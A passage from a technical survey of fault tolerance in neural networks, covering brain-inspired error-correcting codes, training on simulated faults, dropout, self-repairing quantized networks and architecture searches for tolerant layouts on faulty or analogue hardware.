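Repetition works much less well against noise that shifts every value a little. Averaging N copies reduces the noise's standard deviation only by a factor of √N, so making the noise 100 times smaller takes 10,000 copies. To do better, Zlokapa and colleagues used a code found in the mammalian brain. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, and groups of cells with different spacings together identify the animal's position.

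The code stores a number as its remainders after division by several other numbers, called moduli. With moduli of 5, 7, 8 and 9, the number 17 becomes the remainders 2, 3, 1 and 8. Each remainder is divided by its modulus to give a phase, which works like the position of a hand on a clock face. If the only permitted values are 0, 17 and 34, a decoder can compare the four phases it receives with those expected for each value:

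score = Σ cos(2π × difference in phase).

A perfect match adds 1 to the score and an opposite phase subtracts 1. The table shows the scores when the stored value is 17, first with no errors and then with the phase for modulus 5 rotated by half a circle, the largest error a phase can have.

| Candidate | Score with no errors | Score with one phase reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 1.38 |
| 17 | 4 | 2 |
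| 34 | −0.24 | 1.38 |

The decoder still chooses 17. It can do so because the code is redundant, using only three of the 2,520 numbers that the four moduli can distinguish.

In the full design, a group of units decodes its noisy inputs, performs one step of the calculation and encodes the result again, which stops errors from building up. Every unit involved is noisy. The number of moduli needed is approximately

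e^(aσ²) × (1 + 2σ²) × ln(1/error rate),

where a is a constant. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of moduli, but more noise raises it very quickly. Zlokapa and colleagues confirmed this pattern by simulating a noisy network that multiplies two-bit numbers.

The grid code can't reliably correct connections that fail completely, so they combined it with the method for NAND gates that tolerates an error rate of about 9%. They also repeated each phase, as the brain appears to do. With ten moduli and 3,000 repetitions, the protected region extended to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and to failure of about 70% of the connections. Their estimates for biological neurons, 0.5 and 50%, lie inside this region.

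The 70% threshold is so much higher than the earlier 3.72% because the two designs use very different amounts of redundancy. If 70% of 3,000 repeated signals fail, about 900 remain, and chance varies that number by only about 3%. Because the average failure rate is known, dividing the total by the expected share of survivors recovers nearly the right value. Storing one number this way takes 30,000 phase signals.

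Both thresholds are lower limits, since a better design might tolerate more. Zlokapa and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown experimentally that the brain computes this way. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) compares their result with threshold theorems in quantum computing, which guarantee accurate results if the physical parts' error rate is below a critical value and enough resources are available.

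These thresholds apply to networks designed around the code. A trained network doesn't gain this protection by having many units, because its units don't form coded groups and nothing in it decodes and repairs their signals. The thresholds also assume random, independent faults. An attacker who can choose which signals to corrupt could corrupt more of the signals for a single coded value than the code can correct, even if the overall fault rate stayed far below the threshold.

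## Can training make a network tolerant of faults?

Adding units to a network does not protect it if training does not put them to use. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, trained networks of several sizes to sort points on a square into four classes, a task that needs only two hidden units. Adding a third and fourth hidden unit reduced the average harm from disturbing a weight, but not the harm from disturbing the most sensitive weight. The average fell only because the extra units did so little that disturbing their weights caused little harm.

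To get working backups, a developer has to make damage part of what training measures.

### Training on damaged copies

Fault-injection training adds simulated damage to each training step:

1. Run the intact network on some training examples and calculate its error, the clean loss.
2. Draw a fault pattern from the fault model, apply it to a copy of the network, run the same examples and calculate the faulty loss.
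3. Change the stored, undamaged weights so as to reduce a mixture of the two losses.
4. Discard the faults and start again with a new pattern.

The mixture is

(1 − a) × clean loss + a × faulty loss,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the damaged network's performance counts. Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, uses this formula for networks that lose at most one unit. He sets a to the probability that the network is faulty and averages the faulty loss over every unit that might fail, so the total is the loss to expect in service. When many parts can fail together, there are usually too many patterns to average over, and training has to sample them.

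A network with two hidden units shows why this spreads a function over several units. Both units have an activation of 1, and the target output is 1. The loss is the squared error, and a is 0.5.

| Output weights | Intact output | Clean loss | Average loss with one unit silent | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

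Ordinary training cannot distinguish between the first two rows, since both have a clean loss of zero. Their faulty losses differ because a network that relies on one unit stops working entirely when that unit fails.

The weights in the last row give the lowest possible mixture, but they make the network less accurate when intact. The intact output is too high, so that it falls less far short after a failure. The size of this excess depends on a and on the number of units. With a = 0.01, the best weights give an intact output of 1.0025. With a = 0.5 but ten units instead of two, they give 1.05 when intact and 0.94 after one loss. If the output only has to exceed a threshold, errors this small may not matter.

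The method also takes longer, since every step needs at least one extra run of the network. And it depends on spare capacity. The two units in the example can replace each other because they have the same activation. In a real network, training first has to make the units' functions overlap.

### Early methods

Séquin and Clay proposed training networks with randomly failing units in 1990. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* applied their idea and found that intermittent, randomly chosen faults during training could greatly improve tolerance. Tolerance also depended on the training algorithm and the network's starting weights.

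Judd and Munro (1992), in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, studied what such training does inside a network. Their networks were trained to identify which of eight inputs was active, using 30 hidden units that sometimes misfired. Training with these random errors pushed the hidden patterns for different inputs further apart. If the patterns for two inputs differ in only two on-off units, a single misfire can leave the network halfway between them. If they differ in 15, at least eight units must misfire before one pattern is closer to the other. Training thus produced a simple error-correcting code, whereas Zlokapa and colleagues had to design theirs by hand.

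Other researchers disturbed the weights a little instead of silencing units. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, showed that random noise in the weights during training acts like extra penalty terms in the loss. They reported better fault tolerance and better results on new data in two classification problems. For an output that is a weighted sum, Sum gives the penalty as

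s² × Σ(weight × activation)²,

where s is the typical size of the noise relative to the weight. With noise of 10%, the penalty is 0.01 for output weights of 1 and 0, but 0.005 for 0.5 and 0.5. So noise, too, favours spreading the work.

Weight decay, a standard training method, penalises the sum of the squared weights, with or without noise. Mehrotra and colleagues tried three penalties of this type, reasoning that a fault that changes a weight by a given percentage does more harm if the weight is large. All three made networks more tolerant than ordinary training did, but much less tolerant than a method that changed the units directly. That method deleted units that hardly mattered, then copied the most critical unit and halved both units' outgoing weights. On an iris classification task, it cut a network from ten hidden units to four, then built it back up to ten. A six-unit network built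 this way was about as tolerant of large weight changes as the original ten-unit network.

Sum argues that training for the loss of a single unit works much like weight decay, which would explain why weight decay helps. His formula for the best weights leaves out a term, however. With the term restored, the penalty is proportional to

(sum of squared contributions) − (square of the summed contributions).

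The first part discourages reliance on any one unit, as weight decay does. The second part favours a larger total, which is why the best weights in the table were 0.6 each. Weight decay is only a partial substitute for training on faults, because it would shrink these weights below 0.5 and leave the output too low even before a fault.

All these methods reduce average harm. According to Sum's survey, Neti, Schneider and Young instead minimised the largest error that any single-unit fault could cause. The choice matters when a few units are critical. Suppose that losing any of ten units adds 0.02 to the loss in one network, while in another, losing any of nine units adds 0.001 and losing the tenth adds 0.1. The second network has the lower average increase, about 0.011, but its largest increase is five times that of the first. Training on the average therefore suits random damage, while worst-case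 training is closer to what targeted damage requires. Worst-case training also takes a lot of computation, especially when faults are combined. A network with 100 hidden units has 100 single-unit faults to check, but 4,950 pairs.

### Dropout

Dropout, mentioned earlier as a possible reason for GPT-2's tolerance, silences a new random set of units at each training step. This resembles fault injection with no clean run, but developers use dropout to make a network do better on new data, and they expect every unit to work after training. Dropout helps by preventing units from relying too closely on particular other units.

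Because of this different purpose, developers usually set the dropout rate by its effect on accuracy, often far above any realistic failure rate. Most software also scales up the surviving activations during training to keep their average total the same. At a dropout rate of 50%, it doubles them. If the network in the table has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and loses one unit during training, the other still gives an output of 0.5 × 2 = 1. After a real fault, the remaining activation isn't doubled, so the output is 0.5.

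Dropout can still help against real faults. In the experiment by El-Mhamdi and colleagues described in the previous section, networks withstood the loss of 5% of their first-layer units better when trained with a dropout rate close to 5%.

### A penalty on the variance

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of random silencing without drawing any fault patterns. Their theory estimates the variance of the error from the effect of each unit's loss, so they added that estimate to the training loss:

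loss + λ × Σ(gradient × activation)².

Each product estimates the effect of silencing one unit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a given total effect, the penalty is smallest when every unit has an equal effect. Other terms keep the units balanced and neighbouring units similar, as the theory requires.

One calculation covers every unit, whereas dropout has to sample many patterns. But an estimate based on the gradient can miss the effect of losing a unit, because with squared error the gradient is zero on any example that the network gets exactly right. The weights 1 and 0 in the table would receive no penalty, although losing the first unit raises the loss from 0 to 1. Basing the penalty on the output instead of the loss would avoid this.

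In their experiment, a network trained with the penalty was about as resilient as one trained with dropout, though the main paper gives no figures. Nait-Charif and Ito described a cruder method in *A learning algorithm for fault tolerant feedforward neural networks* (1997). In each training cycle, it estimates which weight would cause the largest output error if its connection broke, then reduces that weight.

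### Training against bit flips

Recent work uses fault injection to imitate the errors that radiation causes in digital chips. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one, MobileNetV2, on small colour photographs. Both networks stored their weights and activations as 8-bit integers. Before each run, a program chose a fixed number of bits at random across the network, then flipped them during the calculation.

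Some numbers in these networks, including each unit's running totals, take up 32 bits. Faults in these numbers did more harm because many of the high bits are normally unused. For example, flipping bit 30 of a total of 10,000 changes it by more than a billion. Such faults also made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues left them out and assumed that the hardware would protect those parts.

Fault-aware training let the digit network withstand over 50% more flips than ordinary training did, and MobileNetV2 three times as many, before accuracy fell by more than 1%. With no faults, accuracy was the same after both kinds of training. Vinck and colleagues don't report how much longer fault-aware training took. They also used the same number of faults in training and in testing, so the results don't show how well a network tolerates more or fewer.

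### A network that repairs itself

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, combined training on faults with a repair step that runs while the network is in use. They trained small networks, with about 18,000 to 70,000 parameters, to predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. The weights were 8-bit integers. About two-thirds of the simulated faults flipped a single bit, and the rest flipped several neighbouring bits.

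Each training step runs the network four times: once intact, once with a block of 25% of the inputs set to zero, once with a block of 25% of each layer's incoming weights set to zero, and once with the signs of 15% of those weights reversed. The training loss is the intact run's error plus penalties for any difference between its predictions and those of the damaged runs.

A further penalty makes the repair possible by pushing the numbers in each layer towards combinations of 32 fixed wave patterns, so that healthy values follow a known shape. Suppose the only permitted shape is a row of equal numbers, and a fault changes 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2, 10. The nearest permitted row is 4, 4, 4, 4, and the last number is much further from it than the others. The repair step replaces that number with zero, recalculates the average as 6/4 = 1.5, and puts 1.5 in its place. This is much closer to the original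 2, and in a row of 32 numbers the repaired value would be 1.94. The computer can recalculate the patterns when needed, so the method requires no stored backup of the weights.

Ma and Bloom measured how far each network's error exceeded the best fault-free error as the share of flipped bits increased, then summed the excess over the whole range. The units differ between tasks, so the numbers in this table are comparable only within a row.

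| Task | Full method | Same network, repair off | Fault-aware training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Synthetic test | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| Astronomical redshift | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Particle-jet momentum | 8.96 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Jet-engine life | 4.03 | 6.08 | 5.34 |
| Critical heat flux in boiling | 642 | 823 | 730 |

Switching on the repair reduces the excess error by 23.4% on average. That figure overstates the repair's benefit, because training the network to fit the wave patterns makes it worse when the repair is off. On every task, it then does worse than a network given only fault-aware training. Compared with fault-aware training alone, the full method's average gain is 13.7%, with no gain on redshift.

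Compared with an unprotected network, the full method about doubled the share of bits that had to flip to raise the error by 5%, with a median factor of 2.04. A standard error-correcting code, which repairs one wrong bit in each stored block, increased that share by a factor of 1.62. For a 50% rise in error, the factors were 1.96 for the full method and 1.07 for the code. The code helped less here because long bursts flip more bits in a block than it can repair. When less than 1% of the bits had flipped, however, the code usually left less excess error than the full method.

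The method raised fault-free error only slightly on most tasks. The median increase was 0.3%, but the increase on critical heat flux was 11.8%. A user who could accept at most 5% more error than the unprotected network makes would have to reject the protected network for that task even if no faults occurred. The method also needs 2 to 2.5 times as many multiplications in use if the computer repairs its stored weights once every 256 predictions, and about 130 times as many if it repairs them before every prediction.

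### Does tolerance carry over to other faults?

Developers rarely know which faults a network will have, so training on one kind is much more useful if it also protects against others. Whether it does depends on the fault. If training spreads an output evenly over 100 units instead of ten, a unit stuck at zero or −1 changes the output by only a tenth as much. But, as with Phatak and Koren's copied units, a stuck *weight* can still shift the sum as far as the hardware allows, however many units contribute to it.

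Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, found a similar split in a network that works rather like a lookup table with overlapping entries. Greater generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum. They did not train on faults, so this is indirect evidence. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, warned that a hidden unit can fail in ways that do much more harm than falling silent, and training only with silent units does not expose a network to those failures.

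Some evidence suggests that tolerance can carry over to faults not used in training. Ma and Bloom trained their networks only on blocks of zeros and reversed signs, then tested them on bit flips. When they trained other networks on realistic bit flips of similar severity, the excess error was only about 3% lower on average, and it was higher on three of the six tasks. But all of these networks also had the repair step, which may have evened out differences in training. Dropping the reversed signs from training also made almost no difference. These results suggest that the exact choice of training faults mattered little in this system, but they don't show that fault-aware training would carry over as well on its own. FTT-NAS, the architecture search covered in the next section, also tested its networks on other fault types.

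Tolerance seems to carry over more readily from one fault rate to another. Judd and Munro trained four networks with misfire rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 30%, then tested each at rates from 5% to 100%. The networks trained at higher rates were more robust. Ma and Bloom likewise tested each network over a wide range of fault rates without retraining it.

None of this shows that training on random faults protects against an attacker. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, measured how far apart random and targeted damage can be in ordinarily trained networks. They estimate the effect of a small change in the weights, d, as

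change in output² ≈ dᵀgd,

where g is a table calculated from the output's sensitivity to each weight. If the output is 10u + 0.1v, changing u by 0.1 moves it by 1, while the same change in v moves it by only 0.01. In VGG-11, an image network, fewer than one direction in 10,000 was sensitive by their standard, so a random change almost always fell mainly on weights that mattered little.

VGG-11 had an accuracy of 91% before any changes. Random changes of a fixed total size left it between 88% and 91%, but a change of the same size in a sensitive direction cut it to 13%. Sampling random faults during training would rarely hit such a direction, so the network could have a low average loss under faults and still be vulnerable to changes in that direction.

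### Repair while the damage proceeds

Fault-injection training, dropout and the variance penalty all set the weights before anything fails, and the damaged network then has to work without further changes. Retraining changes the surviving weights after a fault, which requires a way to detect the fault, training data, and time. Mehrotra and colleagues noted that stopping a system to retrain its network may not be feasible. Ma and Bloom's repair step falls between these two approaches because it corrects values in use by a fixed rule, without new training.

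Raghavan and colleagues proposed a faster kind of recovery, in which the surviving weights change while the damaged ones are still fading out. Their method divides the damage into small steps. Each step adjusts all the weights so that the failing ones move towards zero and the output changes as little as possible. In the two-unit network with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, one step might lower the first weight to 0.4 and raise the second to 0.6. The output stays at 1 throughout, and after five such steps the first unit contributes nothing.

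The calculation minimises

dᵀgd − β(d·v),

where v points towards the state in which the failing weights are zero, and β sets how strongly the method pushes in that direction. A limit on the size of d keeps each step small. In effect, the method looks for a path along which the surviving units can take over, if one exists. Piuri's equations for replacing a dead unit, described earlier, often had no exact solution, and this method doesn't need one. It can accept a small change in the output at each step.

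Raghavan and colleagues tested it by removing 30 pattern detectors from VGG-11's early layers and 1,000 units from its later ones. Accuracy collapsed when they shrank the weights to zero without compensation, but stayed above 87% throughout when they compensated. In a second test, they removed 50 detectors from the first layer. The method needed at most ten passes through the training data, while removing one unit at a time and retraining after each removal took 70 passes and produced less accurate networks.

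The comparison is with a slow form of retraining, and both methods started with a list of the units that would be lost. That suits a planned change, such as switching off part of a chip to save power, or a part that is visibly wearing out. If a unit fails without warning, the network has no time to adjust, and until the repair is finished its output depends on the tolerance it already had.

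## Can automated search find tolerant architectures?

Fault-injection training adjusts a network's weights but keeps its layout fixed, whereas architecture search changes the layout, including the operations the network performs, the width of its layers and the connections between them. Architecture search has three parts. The search space is the set of layouts that can be tried. The scorer estimates how well each candidate works, and a search for tolerant networks has to score candidates both intact and damaged. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which layouts to try next, based on earlier scores.

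Scoring is the slow part of the search, because a layout's weights must be trained before its accuracy can be measured. If training takes an hour, scoring 10,000 candidates one after another takes more than a year. Many searches therefore train a single super-network that contains every operation and connection in the search space. Each candidate is a part of the super-network and uses its weights, so scoring it takes only a quick test. These scores are estimates, because a layout trained alone might end up with different weights, so the winning layout is usually trained on its own at the end.

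### A search with faults in the scorer

*FTT-NAS* describes two searches, each for networks that tolerate one kind of fault while classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The networks use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over an image to detect a pattern. A network detects many patterns at once, and the map of where each pattern appears is called a channel.

The first search dealt with faults in activations (called "features" in the paper). These faults occur on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Radiation can corrupt the adder circuits, making a sum too high or too low by a power of two. A value that takes more steps to compute is more likely to be wrong. If it takes M multiply-and-add steps and each fails with probability p, the probability of a wrong value is about M × p.

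The other search addressed stuck weights on memristor chips, which store each weight as the electrical resistance of a tiny component. In the main experiment, 8% of the weights were stuck, 6.7% at zero and 1.3% at the largest size the memory can hold. The paper cites measurements from a real chip with 9.04% of its cells stuck at the limit and 1.75% at zero. This ratio is almost exactly the reverse of the experiment's, so one pair of labels may be swapped. If the measurements are correct as printed, the experiment tested a milder mix of faults than the chip had.

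The search space consists of networks built from repeated blocks called cells. Each cell has six nodes. Two receive the outputs of the previous two cells, and the other four each add two incoming signals. For each signal, the search chooses which earlier node it comes from and which of 11 operations to apply. The operations include several kinds of convolution, a skip connection that passes the signal on unchanged, and no connection. The search designs two types of cell, which gives roughly 10²⁵ possible layouts.

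A small neural network, the controller, makes these choices one by one. Its reward is

(1 − a) × accuracy without faults + a × accuracy with faults.

Fault-injection training uses the same kind of mixture, but here it is used to choose a layout. Suppose one layout scores 90% when intact and 60% when damaged, and another scores 80% and 75%. With a = 0.2, the setting for stuck weights, the first layout has the higher combined score, 84 to 79. With a = 0.5, the setting for faulty activations, the second layout scores higher, 77.5 to 75.

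Each search ran for 100 rounds, and each round had two stages:

1. The controller picked layouts, and the program trained their borrowed weights with simulated faults, using 80% of the training images.
2. The controller picked more layouts, and the program calculated their rewards on the other 20%. When a reward was above the recent average, the program adjusted the controller to make the same choices more likely. When it was below, the program made them less likely.

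The chosen layout then went through fault-injection training of its own.

### How much of the gain comes from the search?

The table gives accuracy with different shares of the weights stuck. ResNet-18 is a standard image network designed by hand.

| Network | Training | No faults | 4% stuck | 8% stuck | 12% stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.7% | 64.8% | 17.8% | 11.0% |
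| ResNet-18 | With faults | 92.0% | 86.4% | 60.8% | 25.6% |
| Searched network | With faults | 90.8% | 86.2% | 69.6% | 38.4% |
| Searched network, twice as wide | With faults | 92.1% | 88.8% | 79.3% | 54.2% |

At a stuck-fault rate of 8%, fault-injection training adds 43 percentage points to ResNet-18's accuracy. Switching to the searched network adds 8.8 points, and doubling that network's width adds 9.7 more. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training. At a rate of 4%, the searched network is no better than ResNet-18, although it has about a quarter as many parameters. The wider version has about as many parameters as ResNet-18 but needs more than three times as many operations.

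Search helped little without fault training. In a simpler version, the controller's reward still included faults, but neither the super-network nor the final network was trained with them. With 8% of weights stuck, the resulting network scored 19.6%, barely above ResNet-18 with ordinary training. For faulty activations, the simpler version produced a network that did much worse than ResNet-18, scoring 22.8% compared with 63.4% when one step in 100,000 failed.

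*FTT-NAS* concludes that developers should combine search with fault-injection training. The results support using both, but they don't show whether the faults were needed during the search, the final training or both. Giving the simpler version's layout a final round of fault-injection training would have helped separate these effects.

### Comparison with random layouts

A searched network can beat ResNet-18 just because the search space contains many good layouts. To check what the controller contributed, the researchers picked five layouts at random from each search space and trained them with fault injection too. These are the results for stuck weights, in order of network size.

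| Layout | Parameters | Accuracy with 8% stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.54 million | 36.7% |
| Random | 1.83 million | 45.6% |
| Random | 1.89 million | 63.6% |
| Random | 2.33 million | 60.3% |
| Random | 2.55 million | 64.0% |
| Searched | 2.71 million | 68.5% |

The searched network scores 68.5% in this comparison and 69.6% in the main results, which gives some idea of how much the figures vary. Two of the five random layouts beat ResNet-18's 60.8%, so the search space accounts for part of the searched network's advantage. Size may account for more of it, because accuracy rises almost in step with the number of parameters and the searched network is the largest of the six. A fair test would compare it with random layouts of the same size.

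For faulty activations, the controller seems to have contributed much more. When three steps in 10,000 failed, the best random layout scored 32.2% and the searched network 51.0%. The searched network was smaller than four of the five random ones, so size can't explain this gap. MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed by hand, also beat every random layout, scoring 47.8% at the same fault rate. Five layouts are a very small sample from either space.

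### Different faults favour different operations

The search for tolerance to faulty activations mostly chose depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately. Suppose a layer has 64 channels and one multiplication in 10,000 fails. An ordinary 3×3 convolution uses nine multiplications per channel, or 576 in total, to compute each output value, so each value has about a 5.8% chance of being wrong. A depthwise 3×3 convolution uses only nine per value, which reduces the chance to 0.09%. The network must then combine the channels, but a 1×1 convolution can do that with 64 multiplications per value and a 0.64% chance of error.

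More channels let a network represent more, but the same calculation shows that they are also risky, because they add steps to every ordinary or 1×1 convolution. *FTT-NAS* therefore predicts that the best width will shrink as the fault rate rises.

The mixture of operations and the way they connected mattered, as well as the choice of operation. With one step in 10,000 failing, a simple stack of five layers of the best operation scored 65.1%, while the original searched network scored 86.2%. The researchers also tried six more elaborate layouts that used only the best operation, including the searched layout with all its other operations replaced. The highest score among these six was 77.5%.

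For stuck weights, the search favoured ordinary convolutions. The researchers suspected that this was because of their weight sizes, since a weight stuck at the limit does more harm when the limit is high. They trained a test network with several kinds of convolution and found that the average weight size was 0.036 for ordinary 3×3 convolutions, 0.112 for 1×1 convolutions and 0.140 for depthwise ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Another possible reason is that a depthwise 3×3 convolution has only nine weights per channel, so one stuck weight affects a large part of the sum.

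Fault-injection training can also change which design looks best. The next table shows accuracy with faulty activations.

| Network | Ordinary training, 1 step in 100,000 fails | Fault-injection training, 1 in 100,000 | Fault-injection training, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| VGG-16 | 21.4% | 77.9% | 11.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 10.0% | 69.0% | 68.1% |

After ordinary training, MobileNet-V2 was the most fragile of the three, but after fault-injection training it lost the least accuracy as faults increased. One likely reason is that it relies on depthwise convolutions, so fewer of its values are wrong at a given fault rate. It needed fault-injection training to tolerate even those few errors.

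The networks also trained at different fault rates. For each one, the researchers used the highest of three rates at which it still scored above 50% without faults. MobileNet-V2's rate was three times ResNet-18's and ten times VGG-16's, but training at that rate lowered its fault-free accuracy from 92.3% to 71.2%. The searched network trained at the same rate as MobileNet-V2 and scored 88.6% without faults.

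A developer who compared these designs after ordinary training would have rejected MobileNet-V2, which turned out to be the best of the three at high fault rates. A search that scores candidates without fault-injection training could also reject the most tolerant design.

The network found for stuck weights also did better than the hand-designed ones when individual bits of a weight were stuck and when bits flipped at random. This suggests that some of its tolerance carries over to other weight faults. The researchers don't report testing it on faulty activations, where the other search favoured different operations. Each search targeted only one kind of fault.

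### Predicting tolerance from the layout

*Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (Schorn, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) estimates a network's tolerance from its layout alone, so the search needs no fault simulation. The estimate builds on a method that divides responsibility for a network's answer among its units. The shares in each layer add up to 1, so the average share in a layer of n units is 1/n. An error in a narrow layer should therefore do more harm, on average, than one in a wide layer.

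Their sensitivity index adds up

λζ / n

over all layers, where n is the number of values the layer passes on. The other two factors are corrections. λ is 4 if the next layer uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of every four values, and 1 otherwise. Max-pooling increases the risk because dangerous errors tend to make a value too large, and the largest value is the one that survives. ζ is 2 if the layer's output is added to that of another layer, and 1 otherwise. If 1% of the values in each of two signals are wrong, in different places, then about 2% of their sums are wrong.

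For example, a network with layers of 1,000, 100 and 1,000 units and no corrections has an index of 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.012. Widening the middle layer to 1,000 units reduces the index to 0.003. Doubling the width of the other two layers instead adds more units but reduces the index only to 0.011. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' variance formula, described earlier, leads to the same conclusion about narrow layers.

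The evolutionary search kept a population of networks and made small changes to them, such as adding a layer, widening one or removing a connection. The index takes almost no time to calculate, as do estimates of the operations and data transfers a network needs, so the program used these measures to decide which new networks to train. It saved more time by reusing weights from the original networks in the modified ones. An inserted layer, for instance, can start by passing its input on unchanged, so the network's outputs stay the same until further training.

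A network stayed in the population only if no other network was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This left networks that made different compromises between the measures. The table shows four of the networks found for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sensitivity index (thousandths) | Test error | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest index | 0.34 | 6.87% | 0.42 |
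| Best balance | 0.97 | 5.63% | 0.13 |
| Most accurate in validation | 4.27 | 5.41% | 0.19 |
| Highest index | 8.89 | 7.52% | 0.05 |

By this index, a network can be more tolerant with little loss of accuracy. The balanced network's index is less than a quarter of the most accurate network's, but its error is only 0.22 percentage points higher, and it uses fewer operations.

Schorn and colleagues tested whether the index predicted real tolerance by randomly flipping 0.3% of the bits in the networks' activations and counting how many answers changed. They repeated this 200 times for each of 50 networks. The correlation between the index and the share of changed answers was 0.741 on CIFAR-10 and 0.898 on a set of traffic-sign photographs. The index accounted for about 55% of the variation between networks on CIFAR-10 and 81% on the traffic signs.

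The index also ranked some networks wrongly. On traffic signs, the most accurate network had twice the index of the lowest-index network, yet fewer of its answers changed when faults were rare. As faults increased, it deteriorated faster than the lowest-index network. Schorn and colleagues suggest that an accurate network has some extra protection that the index doesn't measure. This could be, for example, a wider lead for the correct answer over its rivals.

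An index based only on layout can't detect differences that arise in training. Sager and colleagues' two kinds of addition network, described earlier, had the same layout but different tolerance, so the index would give them the same score. It would also miss a single critical unit in a wide layer. The index is useful for rejecting layouts with narrow points, but a developer still has to test the trained network.

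How a network stores its numbers can also affect its tolerance. Schorn and colleagues kept the layout and training unchanged and compared two ways of converting values to eight bits, one that covers the full range of values, including rare extremes, and one that cuts the extremes off. Covering the full range made most networks significantly less tolerant, because a bit flip can then change a value by more. If the range has to reach 8 instead of 2, for example, flipping the highest bit after the sign changes a value by 4 instead of 1.

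### Searches for analogue chips

More recent searches have concentrated on analogue chips, which store weights as electrical conductances and do their calculations in the memory itself. Here nearly every weight is slightly wrong, and the errors grow with time. Benmeziane, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *AnalogNAS*, give the usual formula for this drift:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G is the conductance, t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν sets the speed of the drift. With ν = 0.05 and a first measurement after one second, a weight falls to 57% of its value after a day and 48% after 30 days. If every weight shrank equally, the chip could correct the error by scaling its outputs back up. But ν varies from one component to the next, so the weights also change relative to each other.

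Benmeziane and colleagues searched a space of about 73 billion layouts, all variations on ResNet. They trained about 1,000 of them with simulated noise, then used the results to train a scorer that predicts how a new layout would rank. It also predicts accuracy after one day, how much accuracy changes over a month, and how much the results vary between chips. The scorer makes a large search practical because most layouts don't have to be trained. They report that an earlier search, NACIM, trained every candidate with noise, which took so long that it had to keep its search space small.

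Benmeziane and colleagues search for the most accurate network within set limits on size and chip use. *Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search for In-Memory Computing* (2024) instead treats the problem as having several goals, as Schorn and colleagues did. Benmeziane and colleagues also ran some of their networks on a real 64-core analogue chip and report higher accuracy than leading existing designs.

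It is hard to judge a search without knowing the best layout it could have found. *AnalogNAS-Bench* (Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by using a much smaller search space. Its cells have six connections with five possible operations each, which gives 15,625 layouts, few enough to test them all. The study simulated how each would run on an analogue chip, using CIFAR-10, after training with and without noise.

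After ordinary training, the median accuracy was 90.41% on digital hardware and 60.70% on the noisy chip. Layout had a large effect on the noisy chip, where two layouts with the same operations in different places scored 86.02% and 44.27%. Accuracy on digital hardware was a poor guide to accuracy on the noisy chip. For two layouts chosen at random, the one that did better on digital hardware also did better on the noisy chip only about two-thirds of the time.

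Training with noise raised the median to 85.49% and made digital accuracy a better guide, correct for about 83% of pairs. Layouts that had scored below 20% on the noisy chip averaged 65.72% after noise training, and some still failed completely. Of the layouts that had scored above 70%, 82.88% ended above 85%. So training and layout both matter here too, and some layouts limit what training can achieve.

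The tolerant layouts used few 1×1 convolutions and many 3×3 ones. Bessalah and colleagues attribute this to the hardware, where a 1×1 convolution uses less of the chip's memory grid and is more exposed to noise. *FTT-NAS* favoured ordinary 3×3 convolutions for stuck weights and attributes this to the size of the weights. Both searches favoured 3×3 convolutions despite using different faults, which is useful evidence for designers even if the reason is uncertain.

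With a good scorer, the search strategy made little difference to accuracy. The table shows accuracy after one day of drift for networks trained with noise.

| Search method | Accuracy after one day |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 90.53% |
| AnalogNAS | 90.04% |
| Random search | 89.93% |
| Evolutionary search | 89.34% |

Random search came within 0.6 percentage points of the best possible result and beat the evolutionary method. However, it used the same scorer as AnalogNAS and evolutionary search, trained on 900 layouts, so its choice wasn't purely random. The layout it chose was also less stable, with accuracy that varied by 3.71 points over a month, compared with 0.79 for the layout found by exhaustive search. A search that considers only first-day accuracy can therefore pick a network whose accuracy is unstable over time.

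All these searches dealt with convolutional networks, mostly on small images. Transformers have different operations and, as the critical outputs in language models show, different weak points, so a preference for 3×3 convolutions doesn't help in deciding how to arrange attention heads.

### Layouts that work with almost any weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for network layouts without training weights. They gave every connection in a candidate network the same weight and tested the network with several values of that weight. The search kept layouts that did well across these values and had few connections. It found small networks that could balance a pole or drive a simulated car without trained weights.

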